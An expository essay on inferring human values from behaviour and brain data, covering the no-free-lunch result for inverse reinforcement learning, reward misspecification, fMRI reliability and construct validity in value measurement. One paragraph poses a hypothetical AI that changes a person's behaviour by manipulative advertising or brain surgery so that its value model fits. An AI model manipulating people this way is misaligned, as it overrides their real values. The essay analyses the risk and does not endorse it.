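Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person, such as Ana, as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function, and $p$ is her choice rule, or planner, which contains all her rationality and biases. Together they produce a policy $\pi = p(R)$, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the AI's favor, that it already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. It can therefore predict everything Ana does and has nothing more to learn by watching her.

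Even then, every reward function $R$ fits Ana's policy $\pi$, because her choice rule could ignore $R$ and return $\pi$ regardless. So her behaviour is compatible with her valuing status, her children, or something as arbitrary as the number of paperclips in her office.

Acting on the wrong $R$ could be costly. Regret is the reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy $\pi'$ the AI might follow,

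$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'', R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi'', R)$$

Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible. Ana's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, including that one.

Scientists deal with this sort of problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they pick a simple one. The main result of the paper is that a preference for simple explanations does not rescue IRL. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

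- Ana values nothing at all, and her choice rule is just the list of what she does.
- She gets 1 point for whatever she actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she maximises her points perfectly.
- She loses 1 point for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she is perfect at choosing the worst option.

For any pair that fits Ana, applying $p$ to $R$ produces her policy. So no such pair, however sensible, can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that program, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

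The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. Define $-p$ as the choice rule that treats any reward function the way $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so reversing both Ana's values and her choice rule leaves her behaviour unchanged. The reversal takes very little code, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish her values from their exact opposite. This seems the most worrying case because a reversed value model looks like an ordinary one, whereas anyone would spot the three absurd pairs.

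Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The proofs assume a language in which operations like negation and picking the largest number are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is reasonable also vary between cultures, and a person may change her mind about which choice was rational. Also, nobody has yet found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

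Critics have pointed out that this establishes only that the reasonable pair is complex. Ana's policy is complex too, since a brain produces it. If her brain does pursue values imperfectly, describing that process may be the shortest way to generate her policy, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. The argument also seems to apply to physics. One could split the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws in absurd ways, such as by using a single law that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

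These criticisms weaken the conjecture considerably. But a value model has to separate Ana's values from her mistakes correctly, which a scientist who only wants to predict her behaviour doesn't need to do. The reversed pair also remains about as simple as the original, whether or not the conjecture is true.

People use simplicity to judge motives. If a man gives little to charity, always in public, and never asks what the money achieved, it is simpler to conclude that he wants to look generous than to conclude that he wants to help the poor and then explain away all three behaviors. But this reasoning assumes that he is reasonably good at getting what he wants.

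### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They are beliefs about what people are likely to value, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Requiring $b$ to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the standard rule's reversed solution.

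The paper also describes a case in which the choice of assumption has practical consequences. An AI changes Ana's behaviour, perhaps by manipulative advertising or even brain surgery, and she then pursues some new aim. Everything she does fits a pair in which she was rational throughout and valued the new aim under those conditions, but it also fits one in which her values never changed and the AI overrode them. A developer who assumes that Ana is always rational has to accept the first explanation, and the developer's system could then make a false value model fit by changing Ana.

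How many assumptions a system needs is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as "this is a bias", and the system generalises well enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, those texts help little, because the system can treat a paper on bias as just another human action.

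In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste. In both, a detail of the situation changes how much someone will pay. We call it a bias if a higher number on the screen makes Ana bid more for wine, but we may call it a preference if a nicer glass does. A more intelligent system wouldn't necessarily draw the line where people do. It would fit the labelled examples and then go wrong on unlabelled ones.

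Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same preferences underlie Ana's actions and her approval, any difference between the two must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, though Martin doesn't think it would remove the need for them. A difference would also show only that at least one of the two is biased, not which one. Ana may stay late because she can't refuse her manager, or she may disapprove of staying late because she thinks a good mother would disapprove.

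Developers can also study people in situations where their mistakes are obvious. If Ana turns up for the school play on the wrong evening, we can safely infer that she mistook the date. With enough such cases, a developer could estimate how Ana errs and use that choice rule where her aims are unknown. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the choice rule and the reward function in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Simulated subjects with known biases allow a cleaner test. The method also assumes that mistakes carry over from one kind of situation to another, but Ana's trouble with dates may be very weak evidence about her trouble with her manager.

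Watching a person in several environments helps with a different problem, such as telling whether Ana stays late for the work or for the recognition. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments can narrow down the reward function under one of the standard choice rules, but they assumed that the rule was known. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the AI already has a complete description of what Ana would do in every situation, so observing her in more environments would add no information.

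Another option is to change how the person answers to suit the rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be influenced to express preferences in a way that conforms more closely to an assumed model. This might be useful when a developer is collecting new comparisons. It can't help with choices already made, such as how Ana spent a year of evenings, and a developer would have to make sure that teaching someone how to answer didn't also change what she wanted.

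### When two reward functions agree only in one place

Assuming the choice rule is correct, a reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. Often, several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data.

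Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the developer will use the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) study three standard choice rules: perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, and a related rule that rewards people for varying their behaviour. For all three, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate could not guarantee the same in a new environment.

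Suppose half of those who apply for promotion at Ana's firm get it. One reward function gives her 10 points if she applies and succeeds, and 0 if she applies and fails. Another gives her 5 points for applying, whether or not she succeeds. Both give an expected 5 points per application, so they predict the same behaviour at this firm. If she moves to a firm where one applicant in ten succeeds, applying is worth an expected 1 point under the first function and still 5 under the second. An AI giving her career advice would need to know which function was right, but it couldn't tell from her choices at the old firm.

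### How small errors in the choice rule spread

The choice rule won't be exactly right either. A mismatch between an assumed model and the real process is called *misspecification*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which kinds of mismatch each rule can tolerate, so that developers know how accurate a rule has to be. Skalse and Abate concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

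Their fuller treatment of the same year identifies two parameters as especially dangerous. One is the discount factor $\gamma$. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. Suppose Ana gives up 3 points now by working late because she believes it will secure a promotion in 50 weeks. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per week, the promotion counts for about 60% of its value, so her choice implies that it is worth at least 5 points to her. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, it counts for under 8%, and the same choice implies at least 39 points. An error of 0.04 in $\gamma$ therefore changes the inferred minimum by a factor of almost eight.

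This is a realistic worry, because most IRL methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, while many behavioural studies suggest that they discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Evans and colleagues have built a version of IRL that assumes an approximation of this pattern.

The other dangerous parameter is the transition function, which describes what actions lead to. If Ana believes that the promotion will bring shorter hours and the system correctly predicts longer ones, the system may infer that she likes long hours. It makes this mistake because its prediction is more accurate than hers. The system can also be wrong about which options the person had. If Ana's manager had already told her to stay, the system would be wrong to count the evening as a choice against going home. Freedman and colleagues found that errors about the available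 options can sometimes be catastrophic.

Some imperfect choice rules may still be useful. Skalse and Abate show that the standard rules tolerate some kinds of error, and they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate choice rules reduced the error in the inferred reward. But a developer can't assume that a small error in the rule will cause only a small error in the inferred values.

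How she measures "nearly" also matters. A system could double every number in Ana's reward function without changing the preferences it represents, yet reverse the ranking of two options just by swapping their values of 3.0 and 2.9. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure of distance that bounds how much reward someone could lose by acting on the wrong function.

### Choosing without assigning values

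All of this assumes that Ana has a reward function to infer. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) showed that people could make the same choices without calculating what an option is worth.

In one example, someone chooses between two gambles, each with a probability of winning and a prize. She could multiply the probability by the prize for each gamble and take the one with the higher result. Or she could check whether the gambles differ more in probability or in prize, relative to the average of each, and take the gamble that is better on that dimension alone.

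Say one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and the other a 50% chance of $14. Multiplying each probability by its prize gives $8 and $7, so she takes the first. Under the other method, the probabilities differ by 0.30 around an average of 0.65, or 46%, and the prizes differ by $4 around an average of $12, or 33%. Probability differs more, so she picks the gamble with the higher probability, which is again the first.

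The two methods always agree. Write the probabilities as $P + p$ and $P - p$, and the prizes as $R + r$ and $R - r$. In this calculation, the capitals are averages and the small letters are half the differences. The first gamble has the higher expected prize when

$$(P + p)(R + r) > (P - p)(R - r)$$

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

$$\frac{p}{P} > -\frac{r}{R}$$

This method compares the relative difference in probability with the relative difference in prize, without calculating what either gamble is worth. Piantadosi and Hayden extend the result to choices with more than two attributes and to people who distort probabilities or discount delayed rewards. They restrict it to choices between two options whose attributes contribute separately to the total, possibly after a mathematical transformation. They also argue that the method could produce brain activity that looks like a value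 signal, even though it doesn't calculate values.

In a published commentary, *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied that the result covers far fewer decisions than claimed. One probability can be higher than another, but apple flavour isn't higher or lower than orange flavour, so he argued that people choosing between juices have to work out how much each is worth to them. Much of the evidence for value signals in the brain comes from choices of this kind. He said the method also fails for lottery tickets with a price, where a ticket's worth is the probability times the prize, minus the cost.

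In *Response*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) rearranged the lottery example so that it again compared only relative differences, which seems to settle that point in their favour. For flavours, they proposed a lookup table that gives each flavour a number before the comparison begins. They accepted that their argument doesn't apply where no such intermediate step is possible.

If the lookup table's number for apple reflects how much someone likes apple, that number is already a small piece of a value model. The argument removes only the final total for each option. Similarly, Ana's evenings at work and at home have few attributes in common, and she may never add up what an evening is worth. But any method that trades recognition against time with her children still needs some measure of how much each matters. So the argument does not show that she has no values to find, but it does show that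 a reward function can predict her choices perfectly and still be wrong about how she makes them. This matters if the report claims to describe what drives her.

### Whether brain data break the tie

If several accounts of Ana fit her behaviour, the next step is to look at the process that produces it. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper uses a poker game to describe when this would help. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet.

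Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that she is probably behind. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we knew that the variable labelled "cards" really represents cards. Brains have no such labels, so someone has to interpret what the brain activity represents before a scan can show which explanation is right.

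*Testing models at the neural level* (Williams, Burke and colleagues, 2021) used brain scans of 27 people, who each made 180 choices between lotteries, to compare three theories of how people value a lottery. Expected utility theory weights the value of each prize by its probability. Prospect theory does the same after distorting the probabilities. The mean-variance-skewness model gives separate weights to the average, spread and lopsidedness of a lottery's payouts.

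The theories are hard to tell apart from choices alone. They correctly predicted 68%, 74% and 72% of choices respectively. Prospect theory and the mean-variance-skewness model made the same prediction 87% of the time, even though the lotteries came from studies that designed them to distinguish theories. When Williams and colleagues re-analysed the gambling study that NARPS had set out to replicate, prospect theory and a mean-variance model agreed on 88% of trials.

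They then asked which theory's values best matched the brain activity. For each region, they calculated their confidence that a theory was the best fit for more people than either rival. The mean-variance-skewness model fit best in the vmPFC and in an upper side region of the prefrontal cortex, with 96% confidence in each. Prospect theory fit best in the striatum and part of the parietal cortex, with at least 98% confidence. No theory was clearly best in the insula. The choices alone had favoured prospect theory with 99% confidence, so the usual practice of comparing brain activity only with the theory that best fits the choices would have hidden these differences between regions.

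This evidence is useful, but the researchers assumed a choice rule to get it. They inferred each person's values by fitting the theories to her choices with the formula given earlier, fixing $b$ at 1. Under that rule, someone who values points at face value would choose the better of two lotteries more than 99% of the time if it were worth 5 points more. Under expected utility theory, a person who chooses less consistently might therefore look like someone to whom extra points matter less and less.

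They also needed a rule linking value to brain activity. They assumed that activity follows the summed value of the two lotteries while the person is considering them, and the size of the difference between their values at the moment she decides. In its simplest form, such a rule is

$$y = kV + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ is the activity in a region, $V$ is the relevant value, and $k$ is how strongly activity responds to it. The scans fix only the product of $k$ and $V$, just as the choices fix only the product of $b$ and a difference in value. If we reverse the sign of $b$, $k$ and every value together, Ana's choices and her scans both stay the same. So adding scans does not by itself rule out the last row of the table.

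A developer can assume that $k$ is positive, as she did for $b$, but this is risky in regions where activity also rises with risk or alarm. To compare the office with the children, she also has to assume that $k$ is the same for both. The rescaling that Cross and colleagues found between single items and pairs suggests that it may not be.

With those assumptions in place, brain data can favour one theory of valuation over another, as they did for Williams and colleagues. But the comparison covers only the theories the researchers included, as they acknowledge, and all three give each lottery a value. The researchers didn't include a method without values, like the one Piantadosi and Hayden described.

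If Ana's striatum and vmPFC calculate value in different ways, the developer has to choose between them to build a single value model. The natural choice is the region that drives her decisions, but Williams and colleagues leave open which region that is and whether it changes with the situation.

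## Reliability and construct validity of value measurements

A developer who has to choose between Ana's striatum and her vmPFC can start by scanning her again to see which region gives the same result, which requires no ground truth. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, as it would be if Ana always bid 5 dollars too much for a family outing. But if a score swings from month to month while Ana stays the same, the developer can't use it to learn what she values.

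### How unreliable measures hide agreement

Psychologists treat a score as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$ that changes from one occasion to the next. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores, as *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* defines it:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(E)}$$

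The word "true" is a little misleading. Ana's true score is the average she would get if she could repeat the same measurement endlessly without changing, so it includes the extra 5 dollars.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what these errors do to the correlation between two measures, $X$ and $Y$:

$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Suppose a scan score has a reliability of 0.4 and a choice score has a reliability of 0.6. If both measured exactly the same attribute, their true scores would correlate perfectly, but the observed scores would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6}$, or about 0.49. If the observed correlation is 0.35, the estimated correlation between the true scores is 0.35 divided by 0.49, or about 0.71, so the true scores may agree fairly well. A developer who looked only at the observed correlation might decide that scans and choices measure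 different things.

The formula assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If people go into the scanner and make their choices on the same day, a bad night's sleep can affect both. The correlation may then exceed 0.49, and the correction will exaggerate the agreement.

Comparing two values adds a further difficulty, because the developer has to subtract one noisy score from another. If both scores have reliability $\rho$ and equal spread, and they correlate at $r$ across people, the reliability of the difference is

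$$\rho_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If each score has a reliability of $\rho = 0.8$ and the two scores correlate at $r = 0.7$, their difference has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtraction removes what the scores have in common and keeps the errors of both. Scans can produce highly correlated scores because someone whose blood flow responds strongly to everything will score high on both the office and the children. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the difference would be as reliable as either of them.

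Repeating a measurement months later also assumes that the true score hasn't changed. For things that fluctuate, *Behavioural and Neural Reliability* recommends other methods, such as comparing the two halves of a single session. If Ana's March and September results disagree, the developer could compare the odd and even trials within each month. If those agree, noise is an unlikely explanation, and either Ana or something about the sessions has changed.

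### Scanning the same people twice

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled 56 articles in which researchers scanned people doing a task and later scanned them again. Its measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and about 0 if the second scan bears no relation to the first.

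The average intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.397 when researchers reported every ICC they calculated, and 0.705 when they reported only those above some threshold. By a common standard, an ICC below 0.4 is poor. Elliott and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for interpreting an individual's score.

They also analysed two newer datasets, in case old scanners and inconsistent methods were to blame. One had 45 people doing seven tasks and the other had 20 people doing four, with two to five months between scans on average. ICCs ranged from 0.067 to 0.485 in the brain regions that each task should engage most.

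The scanner itself seems reliable, since average cortical thickness had an ICC above 0.9 in both datasets. Elliott and colleagues attribute the low reliability to the tasks. Researchers chose them because they make nearly everyone's brain respond in the same way, which leaves little variation between people for a test to detect. In the formula for $\rho$, var($T$) shrinks while var($E$) stays the same. A gambling task that excites every striatum about equally is therefore excellent for showing that the striatum responds to winning money, but poor for showing who cares most about money.

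A value decoder for Ana, by contrast, compares things within one person. Elliott and colleagues left out studies of activity patterns within individuals, which are what the decoder built by Cross and colleagues uses. So 0.397 is a reason for caution about scans in general, but we can't take it as the reliability of Ana's decoder. To measure that directly, the developer would have to show Ana the same photographs in two sessions and correlate the two sets of decoded numbers.

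If the result were poor, she could collect more data from Ana. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ times as much data:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a measurement has a reliability of 0.4, collecting four times as much data raises it to 0.73. Reaching 0.9 takes 13.5 times as much data, so one hour of scanning would have to become 13.5 hours. This is the argument for scanning a few people intensively, as Cross and colleagues did with 14 people over three days each.

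The Spearman–Brown formula may overestimate how much longer measurement improves reliability. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) give reliabilities for resting connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests. Reliability was 0.39 in a study with 6 minutes of scanning per person, 0.48 in one with 20 minutes and 0.79 in one with 60. Starting from 0.39, the formula predicts 0.68 and 0.86 for the longer scans. But the studies also differed in other ways. The people in the 20-minute study were nine or ten years old, an age at which lying still is hard.

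### Why brain–behaviour correlations need so many people

A developer might want to show that people whose brains respond more to prestige also score higher on a questionnaire about status. Marek and colleagues used data from about 50,000 people to estimate how large such correlations tend to be, mostly comparing brain structure and connectivity with cognitive ability and mental health. Among 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, and the largest correlation that replicated in new participants was 0.16.

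Imaging studies typically have about 25 participants. At that size, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation was plus or minus 0.52, so two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same correlation. Researchers would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest 1% of correlations, after correcting for the number tested.

Unreliable scans explain only part of the low correlation of 0.16. The children's connectivity scores had a reliability of 0.48 and their cognitive test scores 0.90, which limits the observable correlation between them to 0.66. If the 0.16 came from those two measures, correcting for their unreliability raises it to 0.24, which is still small.

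Some researchers think these results are too pessimistic for newer methods. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models that predict from many brain regions at once can replicate without thousands of participants. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, add that researchers can improve replicability through study design as well as sample size. For personality, which is closer to values than cognitive ability is, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* urges caution about whole-brain analyses but does not conclude that no link exists.

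Marek and colleagues exempt studies that compare conditions within one person from their call for large samples, because the effects in those studies are larger. So the developer may need only Ana to show that Ana's vmPFC responds more to one photograph than to another. The developer would still need many people to show that this response is related to valuing status.

### Questionnaires repeat better than tasks

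Ana's choices may be no more repeatable than her scans. In *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) had 150 people complete 37 behavioural tasks and 23 questionnaires related to self-control, then repeat them all about 115 days later. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* gives the average reliability as 0.80 for the questionnaires and 0.45 for the tasks. The questionnaire figure is the reliability of scores averaged over two sessions, and the task figure apparently is too. Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula gives single-session reliabilities of about 0.67 for the questionnaires and 0.29 for the tasks.

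Some tasks were much more reliable than others, and measures of how steeply people discount delayed rewards were among the better ones. This helps because small errors in the discount rate can greatly change an inferred reward function.

Indirect tests of attitudes show the same gap. The Implicit Association Test infers racial attitudes from how quickly people sort words and faces, without asking people to report them. In *Are we capturing individual differences?*, the test had an ICC of 0.49, compared with 0.77 for a direct question about racial preference. The direct question may have scored higher only because people gave the same polite answer both times.

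A model can also predict choices well even though its parameters are not very stable. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* fitted a model to the choices of 324 people who traded points against unpleasant pictures and sounds. A year later, the model matched 81% of choices, compared with 11% for guessing. But the ICCs over that year were only 0.52 for the parameter describing how heavily people weighed unpleasantness against points, and 0.46 for the one describing uncertainty. A developer who reported only the 81% would give Ana far too much confidence in the parameter estimates.

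A better statistical model may recover some of the lost reliability. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* compared the usual statistics with hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the noise in individual trials and the differences between people together. The tasks' reliability looked poor with the usual statistics, but good to excellent for almost all of them with the Bayesian models. However, the Bayesian figure estimates how stable the underlying trait would look without the trial noise, which Ana's own score still contains. These models also pull each person's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when that person's data are poor, so an estimate of what Ana values would partly describe other people.

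*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* gives two possible reasons for the gap between tasks and questionnaires. A laboratory task captures a brief moment, whereas a person filling in a questionnaire averages over weeks or years. Researchers also designed many tasks, like the ones in the scanner, to produce the same effect in everyone.

If the developer chose a measure by reliability alone, she would probably choose the questionnaire. But the questionnaire records Ana's own account, which the report contradicts. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* notes that behavioural tasks depend less on people's insight into themselves or their wish to look good. So we also need a way to tell whether a measure reflects the right thing, which psychologists call construct validity.

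### Validation without a criterion

An employer can check a typing test against how fast people type at work. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), asked what to do when no such criterion exists, as with anxiety or intelligence. They proposed stating a theory of how the attribute relates to other attributes and to observable things, then testing whether the scores fit it. They called this web of expected relations a nomological network.

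A small network of predictions about valuing status might include that people with high scores will work late more often when their firm announces who stayed. They should also mind losing a job title more than privately losing an equivalent amount of money. Their scores should have little to do with how fast they read. Each prediction could turn out to be false, though no single result would prove that the score measures how much people value status.

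Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when a prediction fails, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a bad test of the theory. Ana's developer faces the same choice of explanations if high scorers mind losing money more than losing a title. The scores may be bad, or status may matter to people mainly because it brings money. A developer who always blames the theory can defend any score, so she should state her predictions before she sees the results.

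Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. They measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below uses three methods to measure two values in the same large group of people. S is how much a person values status, and F is how much they value family. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different measures of the same value are in bold.

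| | Scan S | Scan F | Choice S | Choice F | Questionnaire S | Questionnaire F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan S | (0.40) | | | | | |
| Scan F | 0.15 | (0.40) | | | | |
| Choice S | **0.38** | 0.05 | (0.60) | | | |
| Choice F | 0.04 | **0.36** | 0.10 | (0.60) | | |
| Questionnaire S | **0.42** | 0.06 | **0.52** | 0.05 | (0.80) | |
| Questionnaire F | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.03 | **0.50** | 0.12 | (0.80) |

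The bold correlations should be high, because different methods of measuring the same value should agree. In this table they are close to the maximum that the measures' reliabilities allow, though they look modest. For example, the correlation between scan and choice is 0.38, and its maximum is 0.49.

All the other correlations should be clearly lower. Those between status and family measured by different methods, such as 0.05, should be the lowest, unless people who value one also tend to value the other. The two scan scores measure different values but share a method, so a quirk of the method can raise their correlation, which is 0.15 here. If the scan scores for status and family instead correlated at 0.35, while the scan and choice scores for status correlated at 0.10, the scans would probably be measuring something like general excitement, and the developer shouldn't call either scan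 score a measure of a value.

With 25 people, the random error in each correlation would obscure these differences. Even with 100, a typical error is about 0.1. The correlations in the table also measure how people differ, so a good result wouldn't show that one person's scan scores rank her own values correctly.

### Thirty-nine measures of risk preference

Risk preference, the tendency to take or avoid risks, is a good test case because many researchers have tried to measure it. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* sorts the methods into three groups. In propensity measures, people report their attitude to risk. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things. In behavioural measures, they do a task, such as pumping up a virtual balloon to earn more money with each pump until it bursts. Usually only the tasks give everyone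 the same opportunity to take risks. On a questionnaire about investing, for example, a person with no money to invest will look cautious.

In 2017 Frey and colleagues gave the same people 39 measures of risk preference. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, average correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 within a group of methods and 0.03 to 0.13 between groups. Even the behavioural tasks barely correlated with one another, so someone who took large risks in a balloon-pumping task might well be careful with lotteries.

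*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule that measures of the same attribute should correlate at 0.5 or more. Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.4 couldn't meet this rule even if they measured exactly the same thing, because their correlation could be at most 0.4. But unreliability doesn't fully explain low correlations. At the same reliabilities, correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.50 and one of 0.08 to only 0.20, so the tasks would mostly be measuring different things.

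Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single number per person that summarises what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor captured 61% of the variance their model explained, and that seven narrower factors covered matters such as health, traffic and choices among lotteries. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85 over six months in a subset of just over 100 people. Many of the behavioural tasks were much less reliable.

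These results may reflect a stable risk preference that the tasks are too noisy to show. But a multitrait-multimethod table suggests that the stable factor could instead reflect a stable self-image, since people who think of themselves as adventurous may say so on every questionnaire. The factor would still measure something real about the person, though not necessarily what makes her place a bet. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* suggests that people's general attraction to risk is a limited guide to how often they take risks.

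*Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking* also found that the brain activity associated with risk taking depends on which measure of risk taking researchers use. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* linked a pathway into part of the striatum to the impulsive side of risk preference. Decoders trained on the balloon task and on questionnaires could therefore differ, even though their developers would call both outputs "risk preference".

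Since researchers have had this much trouble measuring risk preference, it seems unwise to assume that Ana's late evenings, her scans and her own account all measure how much she values status. The developer should collect several measures of this value from many people before relying on any one of them for Ana.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The best-known network for values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He treats a basic value as a broad goal that guides a person across situations, and he wanted a list that people in every society would recognise. His 1992 theory named ten values, based on a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 teachers and students completed in 20 countries. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 19 values, based on answers from 6,059 people in ten countries.

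Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbours, such as power and achievement, have similar motives and should correlate positively, while values on opposite sides should conflict. Cronbach and Meehl's method can test these predictions. Ana's regard for status belongs with power and achievement, and her care for her children belongs with benevolence, on the opposite side. The theory therefore predicts a negative correlation between the S and F scores in the table above. If the correlation were strongly positive, the likely cause would be people who agree with every item.

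In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people read short descriptions of other people and rate how similar each one is to them. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their scores. A person's score for achievement then shows how important achievement is relative to their other values. This correction is reasonable, but it forces some correlations between values to be negative. If ten equally variable scores must sum to zero, the average correlation between them is −1/9, or about −0.11, even if people answer at random. Negative correlations are therefore stronger evidence for Schwartz's circular model of values when they match its predictions about which values conflict most than when they show only that some values conflict.

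The scores also don't measure how much of one value a person would trade for another. They may show that Ana rates benevolence above achievement, but not how many evenings with her children she would give up for a promotion.

Software can now look for Schwartz's values in what people write, so a developer might add Ana's emails to the data from her scans and choices. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used language models to pick out value-laden statements in 791 blogs and score them. They compared the results with those of a dictionary method, which counted words associated with each value in the same blogs. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores for the same group had correlations of only 0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.09. One correlation between different groups was larger in size, at −0.14.

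Ye and colleagues call the correlations weak but read them as support for their method because most have the expected sign. With 791 blogs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.04, so the signs are weak evidence. They also argue that the dictionary often makes mistakes, such as crediting a blogger with someone else's goal because the post contains the word "goal". They may well be right, but then agreement with the dictionary is a weak test of their method.

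Their evidence for stability has a similar weakness. They report that 86.6% of the scores for individual statements agree with the blogger's overall score. But the overall score is the average of those same scores, so some of the agreement is automatic.

People don't agree much about which values a text expresses either. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter). After passing a training exercise, each person scored 30 posts on all 19 values from 0 to 6. The average rank correlation was 0.201 between two people rating the same post, and 0.165 between a person and an unmodified GPT-4o.

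Rank correlation probably understates how much the raters agree. Most values are absent from most posts, and the calculation excludes cases where a rater scores every value zero. If two raters each find only one value, and not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their rank correlation is about −0.05. Epstein and colleagues therefore call their metric extremely conservative and use it mainly for comparisons. On another measure, raters typically differed from the rest of the group by about 1.6 points for caring and 1.0 for achievement.

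Some of the disagreement is systematic, because for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A system trained on such labels could therefore mix the labellers' values into its description of Ana's. Epstein and colleagues also adapted a model to each rater, using 25 calibration answers, which raised its correlation with individual ratings to 0.334. But the adapted model predicts how a rater will read a post, which is different from what she values.

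### Recovering the circle from words alone

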